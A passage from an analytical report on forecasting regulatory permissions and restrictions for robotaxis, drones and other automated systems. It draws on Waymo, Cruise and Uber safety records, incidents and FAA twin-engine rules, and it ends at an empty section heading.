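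Waymo's plans for 2026 show why the wording of a promise matters. In December, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was "laying the early groundwork" for service in over 20 additional cities in 2026, which could mean opening in those cities or only preparing to. Dallas opened to everyone on August 4, 2026, while Waymo was also preparing driverless operation in four other cities, initially for employees (Waymo, 2026). Houston followed on August 20.

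Regulators have tended to overrun official deadlines by fairly similar factors. Nuro's review took 2.7 times as long as the government had promised. The FAA took 3.6 times as long as Congress allowed for its BVLOS proposal, and India's rules for retail trading algorithms took 2.4 times as long as planned to apply in full. Doubling or tripling an official target is a reasonable first correction, although there are few cases here and people remember some of them because they were late. The correction does not suit legal maximums, since CPUC staff have decided all three of Waymo's expansions well within the 330 days allowed.

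### Earlier forecasts

Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every year since. He also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true, even late. Zero successes in 18 independent predictions would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 15%, but these predictions were not independent, since the whole industry shared the same optimism, and Brooks had picked them to illustrate hype.

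His own predictions are mostly that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is easier to get right than a median date, because it remains correct if the event happens decades later or never. He was still too pessimistic about one important case. He had expected no taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032, but by the start of 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one. He withheld full credit because remote staff sometimes help the cars. A forecaster interested in permissions would count the service anyway, since California had allowed it.

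Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Three weeks later, Tesla gave its first passenger rides without a monitor. By September its robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationwide as Tesla in October. Discounting Musk's dates had worked well for years, but that was a poor reason to conclude that the service would never come.

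Forecasting platforms have done better than either the executives or the strongest skeptics, on a small number of questions.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US states with public driverless Waymo service on January 1, 2026 | Median of 4.1 in November 2024 | Four, from the cities Brooks lists |
| US metropolitan areas with Waymo service at the end of 2025 | In January 2025, 45% on four or five and 30% on six or seven | Six or seven |
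| Tesla robotaxis at level 4 by the end of August 2025 | 12% in May 2025 | Disputed, but no public rides without a monitor by then |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024 | 1% at the end | No |
| Waymo service open to the public before July 1, 2018 | 15% at the end | Closed as Yes |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *In how many US states will Waymo's rider-only ride-hailing service be available* (2024). Its forecasters barely changed their estimate over the following year, and it was 4.24 states in August 2025. The second row comes from Manifold's *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, where the answer given the highest probability was slightly too low. San José probably accounts for the error, because Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* counted it separately from San Francisco. Waymo did not get permission to charge for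 rides in San José until May 2025.

The Tesla estimate in Manifold's *Will Tesla offer a Robo-Taxi service by the end of 2025?* was sensibly lower than Musk's promise of a June launch at level 4 implied. The Las Vegas question in Barnett's *Longbets series* (2020) is weaker evidence, because its final forecast of 1% mostly reflects how little time was left. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 but could not charge fares.

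The apparent miss on Waymo in 2018 was largely a matter of definition. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) resolved Yes because of Waymo's Early Rider program, even though under a clarification issued three months earlier, the program in its current form was not enough. Scoring past forecasts of permissions therefore requires checking how each question was resolved as well as the percentage forecast.

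Several longer forecasts have yet to come due. In *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020), a small group of Metaculus users expected 5% of Americans to have access to level 4 driving by October 2028 and 20% by May 2034. The World Economic Forum, in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also expected large robotaxi services to remain limited to select cities for a decade.

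### Capability and permission

Unlike the car executives' promises, which were too optimistic, recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

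Todd, a writer on AI, included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

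Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the coming year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

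Forecasts of permissions should not necessarily move forward by the same amount. A permission comes only after an applicant is ready to file and the authority has finished its work. Better AI can bring the filing forward, but it does not shorten a 20-day protest period, a public comment period or the wait for a scheduled vote. If a company is ready two years earlier than expected and the procedure takes as long as before, permission comes about two years earlier. If the company has already filed, better AI may change the date very little.

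Brooks makes a related distinction between the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy. Todd's results fit this distinction. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology. The Metaculus estimate for Waymo's states was also nearly exact over a period when many capability forecasts fell behind actual progress. One question about one company is weak evidence, but it shows that forecasters can underestimate capabilities without underestimating deployment.

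The separation is weakest where a developer or user grants the permission. Neither has to hold a vote or wait for comments, so they can give a more capable coding agent new freedom on the day of its release by changing one setting.

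## Adjusting for accumulated safety data

A base rate is the same for every applicant, whether its system has a spotless safety record or a poor one. None of the main permissions for robotaxis, drones or trading algorithms appears to have depended on a published accident rate, although many people expect restrictions to loosen as evidence of safety builds up. If restrictions did loosen this way, a forecaster could work out the date of a permission from the evidence. In aviation, one rule does work roughly this way, the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport.

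### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of causing some event, such as a death, in each mile it drives. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to exp(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

> exp(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

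Under the rule of three, a million miles without an event rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about three events per million miles. That limit rises to 4.7 if one event occurs in those miles and 6.3 if two do.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

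The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its death rate was lower. The same test for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. That is still true for deaths, but one company has now driven far enough to provide strong evidence about injuries.

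### Waymo and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). The reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it was 95%, or about three crashes compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

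Waymo's researchers did this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. Their human benchmark starts from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, whereas companies like Waymo must report even minor crashes to NHTSA.

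Without the last correction, which favors Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag opened, and its rate of those was 82% lower than the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and incidents off public roads, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.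 *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

IIHS still relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Other robotaxi companies do not disclose their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo is therefore the only American robotaxi company for which a forecaster can adjust for safety data.

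### What critics dispute

Several researchers interviewed in January for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) doubted the comparison. Henry Liu, who leads a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. IIHS published one six months later. Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also use faster roads. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark addresses much of this objection, but also means the 82% figure does not apply to freeways.

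Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using crash reports from all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was carrying someone, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

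Koopman's point about how often a crash hurts somebody is sound, but Waymo also has far fewer crashes. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show about the same improvement as the injury figures.

A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects this. By Waymo's own count, it has about one serious crash per 90 million miles, while American drivers overall have about one road death per 80 million miles. For Impact NYC's claim to be true, the for-hire fleet would need fewer serious injuries and deaths combined per mile than ordinary drivers have deaths alone. Impact NYC may have counted serious crashes differently for Waymo and the for-hire fleet.

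The critics' strongest argument is about deaths. By the time Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this gave Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver. But a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would still have two or more over that distance about 19% of the time.

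Raifman's comparison is also uneven because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo, while the national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles. When two ordinary cars collide and one person dies, both drivers have been in a fatal crash, so the average driver is in one more than once every 80 million miles.

The record also does not rule out a death rate for Waymo above the national one. Even if Waymo had no further fatal crashes up to June 2026, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national death rate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

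Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove nearly 100 million in the first half of 2026. The company would need about nine more years to reach 2 billion at that pace, or under three if its yearly mileage kept doubling. A regulator that waited for proof about deaths would have to let the fleet grow to get it.

### Twin-engine airliners

The FAA faced a similar problem with airliners. It feared the loss of both engines far from land, but that was too rare to count, so it measured the more common event of a single engine shutting down in flight.

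In 1953, US rules barred airliners with two or three engines from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. The rules exempted three-engine planes starting in 1964. A later program called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations", relaxed the limit for two-engine planes. The table combines dates from FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) with the rates in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the airworthiness standard.

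| Maximum time from an airport | Date | Time since the previous step | Highest shutdown rate allowed, per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | | No fixed rate |
| 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | 1977 | 24 years | No fixed rate |
| 120 minutes | June 1985 | 8 years | 0.05, with repairs expected to bring it down to 0.02 |
| 180 minutes | December 1988 | 3.5 years | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | March 2000 | 11 years | 0.02 |
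| More than 180 minutes, in certain regions | February 2007 | 7 years | 0.01 |

The 0.05 comes from the 1988 guidance, which kept 120 minutes as a separate category. A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. If the two engines fail independently, the risk of losing both on a given route is proportional to the square of this rate, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes the model behind this reasoning. The FAA's advisers found that at a rate of about 0.01, engine failure no longer justified a limit on distance, and other dangers such as fire mattered more.

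A new combination of airplane and engine normally had to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in service before the FAA would assess it. A forecaster can turn a requirement like this into a date. By the FAA's arithmetic, 100 twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day log 730,000 engine-hours a year, so they would reach 250,000 in about four months, while ten planes would need more than three years. An airline then had to fly a type for a year before it could use the 120-minute limit, and for another year at 120 minutes before it could use 180, although the FAA could shorten both periods.

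The test is looser than a statistician might want. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours give a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95% upper bound for that record is 0.042. The FAA accepted the observed rate but also relied on other safeguards, and its decision was "never limited to engine reliability alone", according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). For example, planes also needed at least three independent sources of electrical power and cargo-fire systems that would last through the longest diversion.

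An airplane that met the threshold could use the existing maximum, but raising the maximum required a separate decision. In March 1999 the airlines asked for 207 minutes, and the FAA agreed ten months later. In June 2000 it gave an advisory group one year to draft a permanent rule. The group took two years, and the final rule came out in January 2007. Meanwhile, the rate for engines had improved from about 0.02, which the FAA had once thought the best achievable, to 0.01 or better. The data were a good guide to when individual airplanes would qualify, but the FAA's own procedure mattered at least as much to when the general limit would rise.

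A single shutdown would put an airline with ten planes above the 0.01 threshold for a whole year, so the FAA said it would not revoke an approval because of the shutdown rate alone. It would first look for a common cause.

### Did data predict permission in the three histories?

| Authority | Evidence required in advance | Maximum failure rate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV, 2026 rules | 50,000 test miles at each stage, and a safety case | No | Too recent to judge |
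| CPUC | A DMV permit and a passenger safety plan | No | Approved all six applications, without steadily shorter waits |
| FAA, drone exemptions | Safety no worse than under the existing rule | No | Many individual exceptions but no general BVLOS rule |
| SEC, short-sale price tests | None, though the SEC ran its own controlled trial | No | Repealed the tests 772 days after the trial began |
| NYSE, second collar | None | No | Kept the collar for ten years after a study found little benefit |

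California's minimum test mileage measures experience, not safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's benchmark. The minimum is still useful to a forecaster because a company that hasn't met it, as Tesla hadn't, can't get the permit.

Waymo's filings give little sign that a longer safety record speeds up approval. The company had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and its next request to the CPUC took 54 days. By the end of 2025 it had driven about 171 million, and its next request took 198 days. The later request was much larger, so the longer record may still have helped. But when CPUC staff asked for more information, they asked about unaccompanied children and service disruptions, which a crash rate does not cover.

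In the trading cases, the SEC's Regulation SHO pilot led to a relaxation, though the SEC does not appear to have set a pass mark beforehand. Evidence against the NYSE's collar, by contrast, did not promptly lead to a relaxation.

Safety data may matter more inside companies than at agencies. Waymo tests each software release against its own acceptance criteria before letting it drive without a person, and it decides for itself when to start using many of its permissions. A strong record should therefore make a forecaster more confident that a company will apply and that the authority won't refuse. Where the authority has published no threshold, a strong record is only a weak reason to expect a faster decision. It should raise the 60% chance that CPUC staff approve a filing within 90 days by at most a few percentage points.

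### Failures that the average does not cover

A crash rate reflects the conditions a fleet has already driven in. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped, blocking major intersections. That month Waymo also issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Either problem could worry a regulator without causing an injury. Waymo's published comparison was also no guide to safety on freeways, and California barred Waymo's cars from them in November 2026.

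The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial. When every car runs the same software, a thousand cars in the same blackout are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The fleet's total mileage therefore overstates its experience with rare events that affect a whole city.

### After a software update

Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new software could be much worse than the old. Waymo replies that splitting the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics, and that recent driving already makes up most of the total.

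Waymo could quickly replace the injury data it would lose under Koopman's proposal. It drives nearly 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have two or three, so a serious decline in safety would show up within weeks. For deaths, a reset would discard almost all the evidence, since even 275 million miles without a death would take well over a year to drive again. AI agents have the same problem whenever a developer replaces the underlying model.

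The FAA gives new airliners partial credit for experience with the manufacturer's earlier models. A manufacturer can qualify a new airplane with 15,000 engine-hours in service instead of 250,000 if it shows that it has fixed the relevant faults of its earlier models and the new airplane passes extra tests. With still more testing, the airplane needs no service record, an option the FAA introduced for the Boeing 777.

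A forecaster can count miles driven on earlier software at a fraction of their value. If they count for a quarter, a company with 200 million old miles and 20 million new ones has the equivalent of 70 million new miles. The fraction depends on the forecaster's judgment of how much the software update changed, and outsiders often have little to base that on.

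## Adjusting for incidents

Regulators and companies have withdrawn permissions within days of an incident, even from a company with a good average safety record, but have been much slower to restore them. Each restriction in this section applied to only one company, and two of those companies gave up the restricted program before anyone lifted the restriction.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while Uber's software was driving.

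Uber stopped testing in all its cities the day after the crash. A week later, on March 26, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state without announcing conditions for lifting the suspension. Uber closed its Arizona program 58 days later.

Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on December 20, with Pennsylvania's permission, on a short route at low speed and with two employees in the car. In California, it let its testing permit expire at the end of March 2018 and did not get another until February 2020. A dataset of formal suspensions would omit that gap of almost two years.

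### Cruise in San Francisco

On August 17, 2023, a week after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

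DMV officials said that Cruise had not shown them the dragging when they met the day after the crash, and that they received the full video on October 13. The DMV acted 11 days after that date. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what it showed.

Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take before applying for reinstatement but set no timetable. The driverless permits were still suspended on December 10, 2024, 413 days after the suspension began, when General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

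### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, and the outage stopped many Waymo cars. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on the evening of the outage and resumed it the next day. Neither the DMV nor the CPUC announced a restriction. Any official effect came later and was indirect. CPUC staff asked Waymo about major service disruptions 132 days after the outage, during their review of its 18-county expansion.

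### Waymo's two freeway pauses

Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, within months of the company opening freeway rides to the public. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) starts with six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures. The report doesn't give dates for those restrictions.

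On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until Waymo had identified and addressed the causes.

Waymo confirmed on May 21 that it had paused rides on all US freeways. Regulators said they were monitoring the situation (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). Waymo decided on a recall on June 8 and began updating the 3,871 affected cars on June 16. The new software recognizes construction zones better and slows down when it detects a possible one.

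Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, 37 days after the restriction. The public had to wait until July 29, 71 days after the restriction, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Phoenix was the first area to resume. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said it was resuming in all its freeway areas, "including areas with construction".

The fix did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The DMV emphasized two events. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of the car, according to *Waymo Is Banned From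 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

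The order did not become public until November 17, six days after it took effect, so a forecasting question that closed on November 15 could easily have resolved incorrectly.

Waymo then halted freeway rides in every state, although the DMV has authority only in California. Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19 it filed two recalls, and Rivers reports that both appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with an update. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and on November 30 the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

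To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The table counts days in force from the date of each restriction. Censored figures run to November 30, 2026, or to the event that ended the wait early.

| Incident | Who restricted | Days after incident | Scope | Condition for lifting | Days in force |
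|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, fatal crash, March 18, 2018 | Uber | 1 | All Uber tests on public roads | Uber's own safety review | 276, then Pittsburgh only |
| Same crash | Governor of Arizona | 8 | All Uber tests in Arizona | None announced | At least 58 (censored) |
| Cruise, fire truck, August 17, 2023 | DMV, by request | 1 | Half of Cruise's fleet | End of the investigation, with any faults corrected | At least 67 (censored) |
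| Cruise, pedestrian, October 2, 2023 | DMV | 22 | All Cruise's driverless cars in California | Requirements met to the DMV's satisfaction | At least 413 (censored) |
| Waymo, power outage, December 20, 2025 | Waymo | 0 | All Waymo rides in the Bay Area | None announced | 1 |
| Waymo, construction zones, May 18, 2026 | Waymo | 1 | Waymo on all US freeways | Causes identified and addressed | 71, until public rides |
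| Waymo, construction zone, November 5, 2026 | DMV | 6 | Waymo on California freeways | Proof of effective correction | At least 19 (censored) |
| Same incident | Waymo | 12 | Waymo on all other US freeways | A working remedy | At least 13 (censored) |

The authorities took a median of seven days to impose their four restrictions. The CPUC's median waits for granting permission were 54 days for staff decisions and 237 days for votes. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it omits incidents that led to no restriction and because the two kinds of wait start from different events. Even so, restrictions clearly came faster than permissions, and the procedures explain much of the difference. For example, the DMV's freeway order took effect at once, with no application or protest period.

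Restrictions on a whole industry take longer to impose. After the flash crash and Knight Capital's failure, US authorities took between 35 and 840 days to adopt new limits on trading.

### What makes an authority react harshly?

Severity alone does not explain which incidents lead to restrictions. The death in Tempe and the dragging in San Francisco led to two of the broadest restrictions. But in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions only federal investigations in response. Ten months later the DMV imposed its freeway ban over incidents that had injured nobody.

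A company's openness may matter too, since the DMV cited misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise. But the governor suspended Uber even though it had grounded its cars within a day and cooperated with the police. The police released the car's video of the crash, which the governor called disturbing in the suspension letter.

It also matters whom a company is open with. In May 2026 Waymo told the public only that it was working on "recent technical learnings", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. After a passenger posted videos of a frightening freeway ride, Waymo replied that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). Its recall report to NHTSA gave the count of seven cars. The DMV did not announce an order at that time, so a vague public statement did not by itself bring a harsh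 response.

Recurrence has the best direct evidence, because the DMV gave repeated incursions as its reason for the November order. Waymo's school bus violations are the counterexample. Its December 2025 recall concerned cars that stopped for a bus but sometimes drove on before the bus's lights stopped flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). More violations followed, most of them after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. NHTSA responded in November 2026 by opening an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. This response may have been milder because NHTSA can order a recall but does not issue Waymo's operating permits.

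A new kind of failure might also alarm an authority more than a familiar one, but the evidence is mixed. Cruise was restricted after its car dragged a person already trapped beneath it, a danger few people had considered. A citywide stoppage of robotaxis during a blackout was also new, but it brought no restriction. No regulator publicly restricted Waymo when its cars on faster roads slowed for flooded lanes without stopping, a defect that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. Waymo did pause its own service in Atlanta. The November ban followed a familiar kind of failure.

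The May and November freeway incidents are similar on all four measures, yet only the November incidents led to a public DMV order. A DMV spokesperson mentioned "prior restrictions" after the May incidents, but it is unclear from KQED's report who imposed them. If Waymo did, the main difference is that by November the company had already reported fixing the problem.

The nine incidents or series of incidents in this section, six of them involving Waymo, are too few to support a rule that combines factors such as serious injury, recurrence after a supposed fix and an authority with the power to withdraw the permission. Four yes-or-no measures allow 16 combinations, so it would be easy to write a rule that fits most of these cases. Recurrence after a fix deserves the most weight for now because an authority has named it as a reason.

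An authority's legal powers also affect the scope of a restriction. In 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet and later suspended its driverless permits. Its 2026 rules allowed it to bar Waymo from freeways without suspending the rest of its driverless operations. The narrower response to Waymo may reflect the DMV's more flexible powers as much as less serious incidents.

The same rules let local emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area until an incident is over, according to Sierra Daily News. Forecasters should leave these short-lived restrictions out of a count of re-tightenings, because they would soon outnumber all the others.

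### Effects on rivals

California regulators kept issuing permits to other companies after the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. The DMV began accepting applications for driverless tests 15 days after Herzberg's death, as it had already planned, and approved Waymo's in October 2018. At that time, 60 other manufacturers had permits to test with safety drivers, according to *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018).

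Cruise and Waymo are a closer comparison because the California DMV (2021) gave both companies deployment permits on the same day. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles 79 days after suspending Cruise. CPUC staff then took 42 days to approve paid rides there, the shortest of Waymo's four waits. Without the date of Waymo's application to the DMV, outsiders cannot tell whether the Cruise crash delayed the DMV's approval.

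Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, voluntarily paused their own tests on public roads after the Tempe crash.

In all three cases, involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo, the authority that restricted the company did not restrict its rivals. With only three cases, the true chance that an authority would also restrict rivals could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A failure in software or hardware that several companies share would be a better reason to expect wider restrictions, but none of these incidents tested that.

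### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change what governments pay attention to. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

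A disaster can push an issue up the political agenda, and groups that already wanted change can use it to argue for their proposals. One of Birkland's main examples is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and the president signed a law on it 512 days afterward. Hurricanes do much more damage, but Birkland found that they tend to produce less debate about policy, partly because fewer organized groups campaign on the subject.

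San Francisco's power outage fits the definition well because residents and officials saw the stopped cars at the same time. San Diego's transit agency later cited the outage when it protested Waymo's expansion, the kind of use Birkland describes. The Cruise dragging incident fits less well because the DMV learned of it before most of the public did.

His work is more useful for forecasting new laws and general rules than for forecasting orders against one company. A legislature has to find time for an issue and assemble a majority, but the DMV did not have to do either to restrict Waymo. To forecast a general rule after an incident, it helps to check whether an organized group already has a proposal. The word "potential" also matters, because it is hard to know beforehand which events will have this effect.

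### Revising the forecast

After an incident, a forecaster should first separate the affected permission from the company's other applications. In 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's 18-county expansion 88 days after the May freeway incidents and only 16 days after public freeway rides resumed. A freeway incident is therefore a weak reason to lower the estimated chance of an unrelated approval by another agency, and an even weaker reason to lower it for a rival's application. In either case, a reduction of a few percentage points is reasonable.

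The old base rate no longer applies to the affected permission, so the forecast should use how long past restrictions lasted. The eight restrictions in the table were in force for a combined 918 days, and companies lifted three of them. If restrictions end at a constant rate, the chance that one ends within 90 days is 25%, or 18% without the one-day pause for the power outage.

None of the four restrictions that authorities imposed has ended with the authority restoring the permission, over a combined 557 days. By the rule of three, this record is consistent with a chance of up to 38% that a permission is restored within 90 days. This estimate is rough because it combines very different restrictions, and because Uber and Cruise gave up while Waymo is still trying to regain its permission.

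A reasonable estimate is that the DMV has about one chance in three of lifting its ban on Waymo's freeway service by the end of February 2027. After the May incidents, Waymo took 71 days to return paying riders to freeways, and it didn't need the DMV's approval. Now it does, its earlier fix has failed, and at the end of November it did not yet have a remedy. On the other hand, the order covers only one function, Waymo is still testing on freeways, and the DMV must lift the restriction once the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

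Forecasts made before any incident should also allow for one. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but the rides were unavailable in California for at least 90 of roughly the next 380 days, or nearly a quarter of the time. The probability that a company will be using a permission on a particular day may therefore be well below 100%, even if the company already has that permission.

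## Adjusting for politics and procedure

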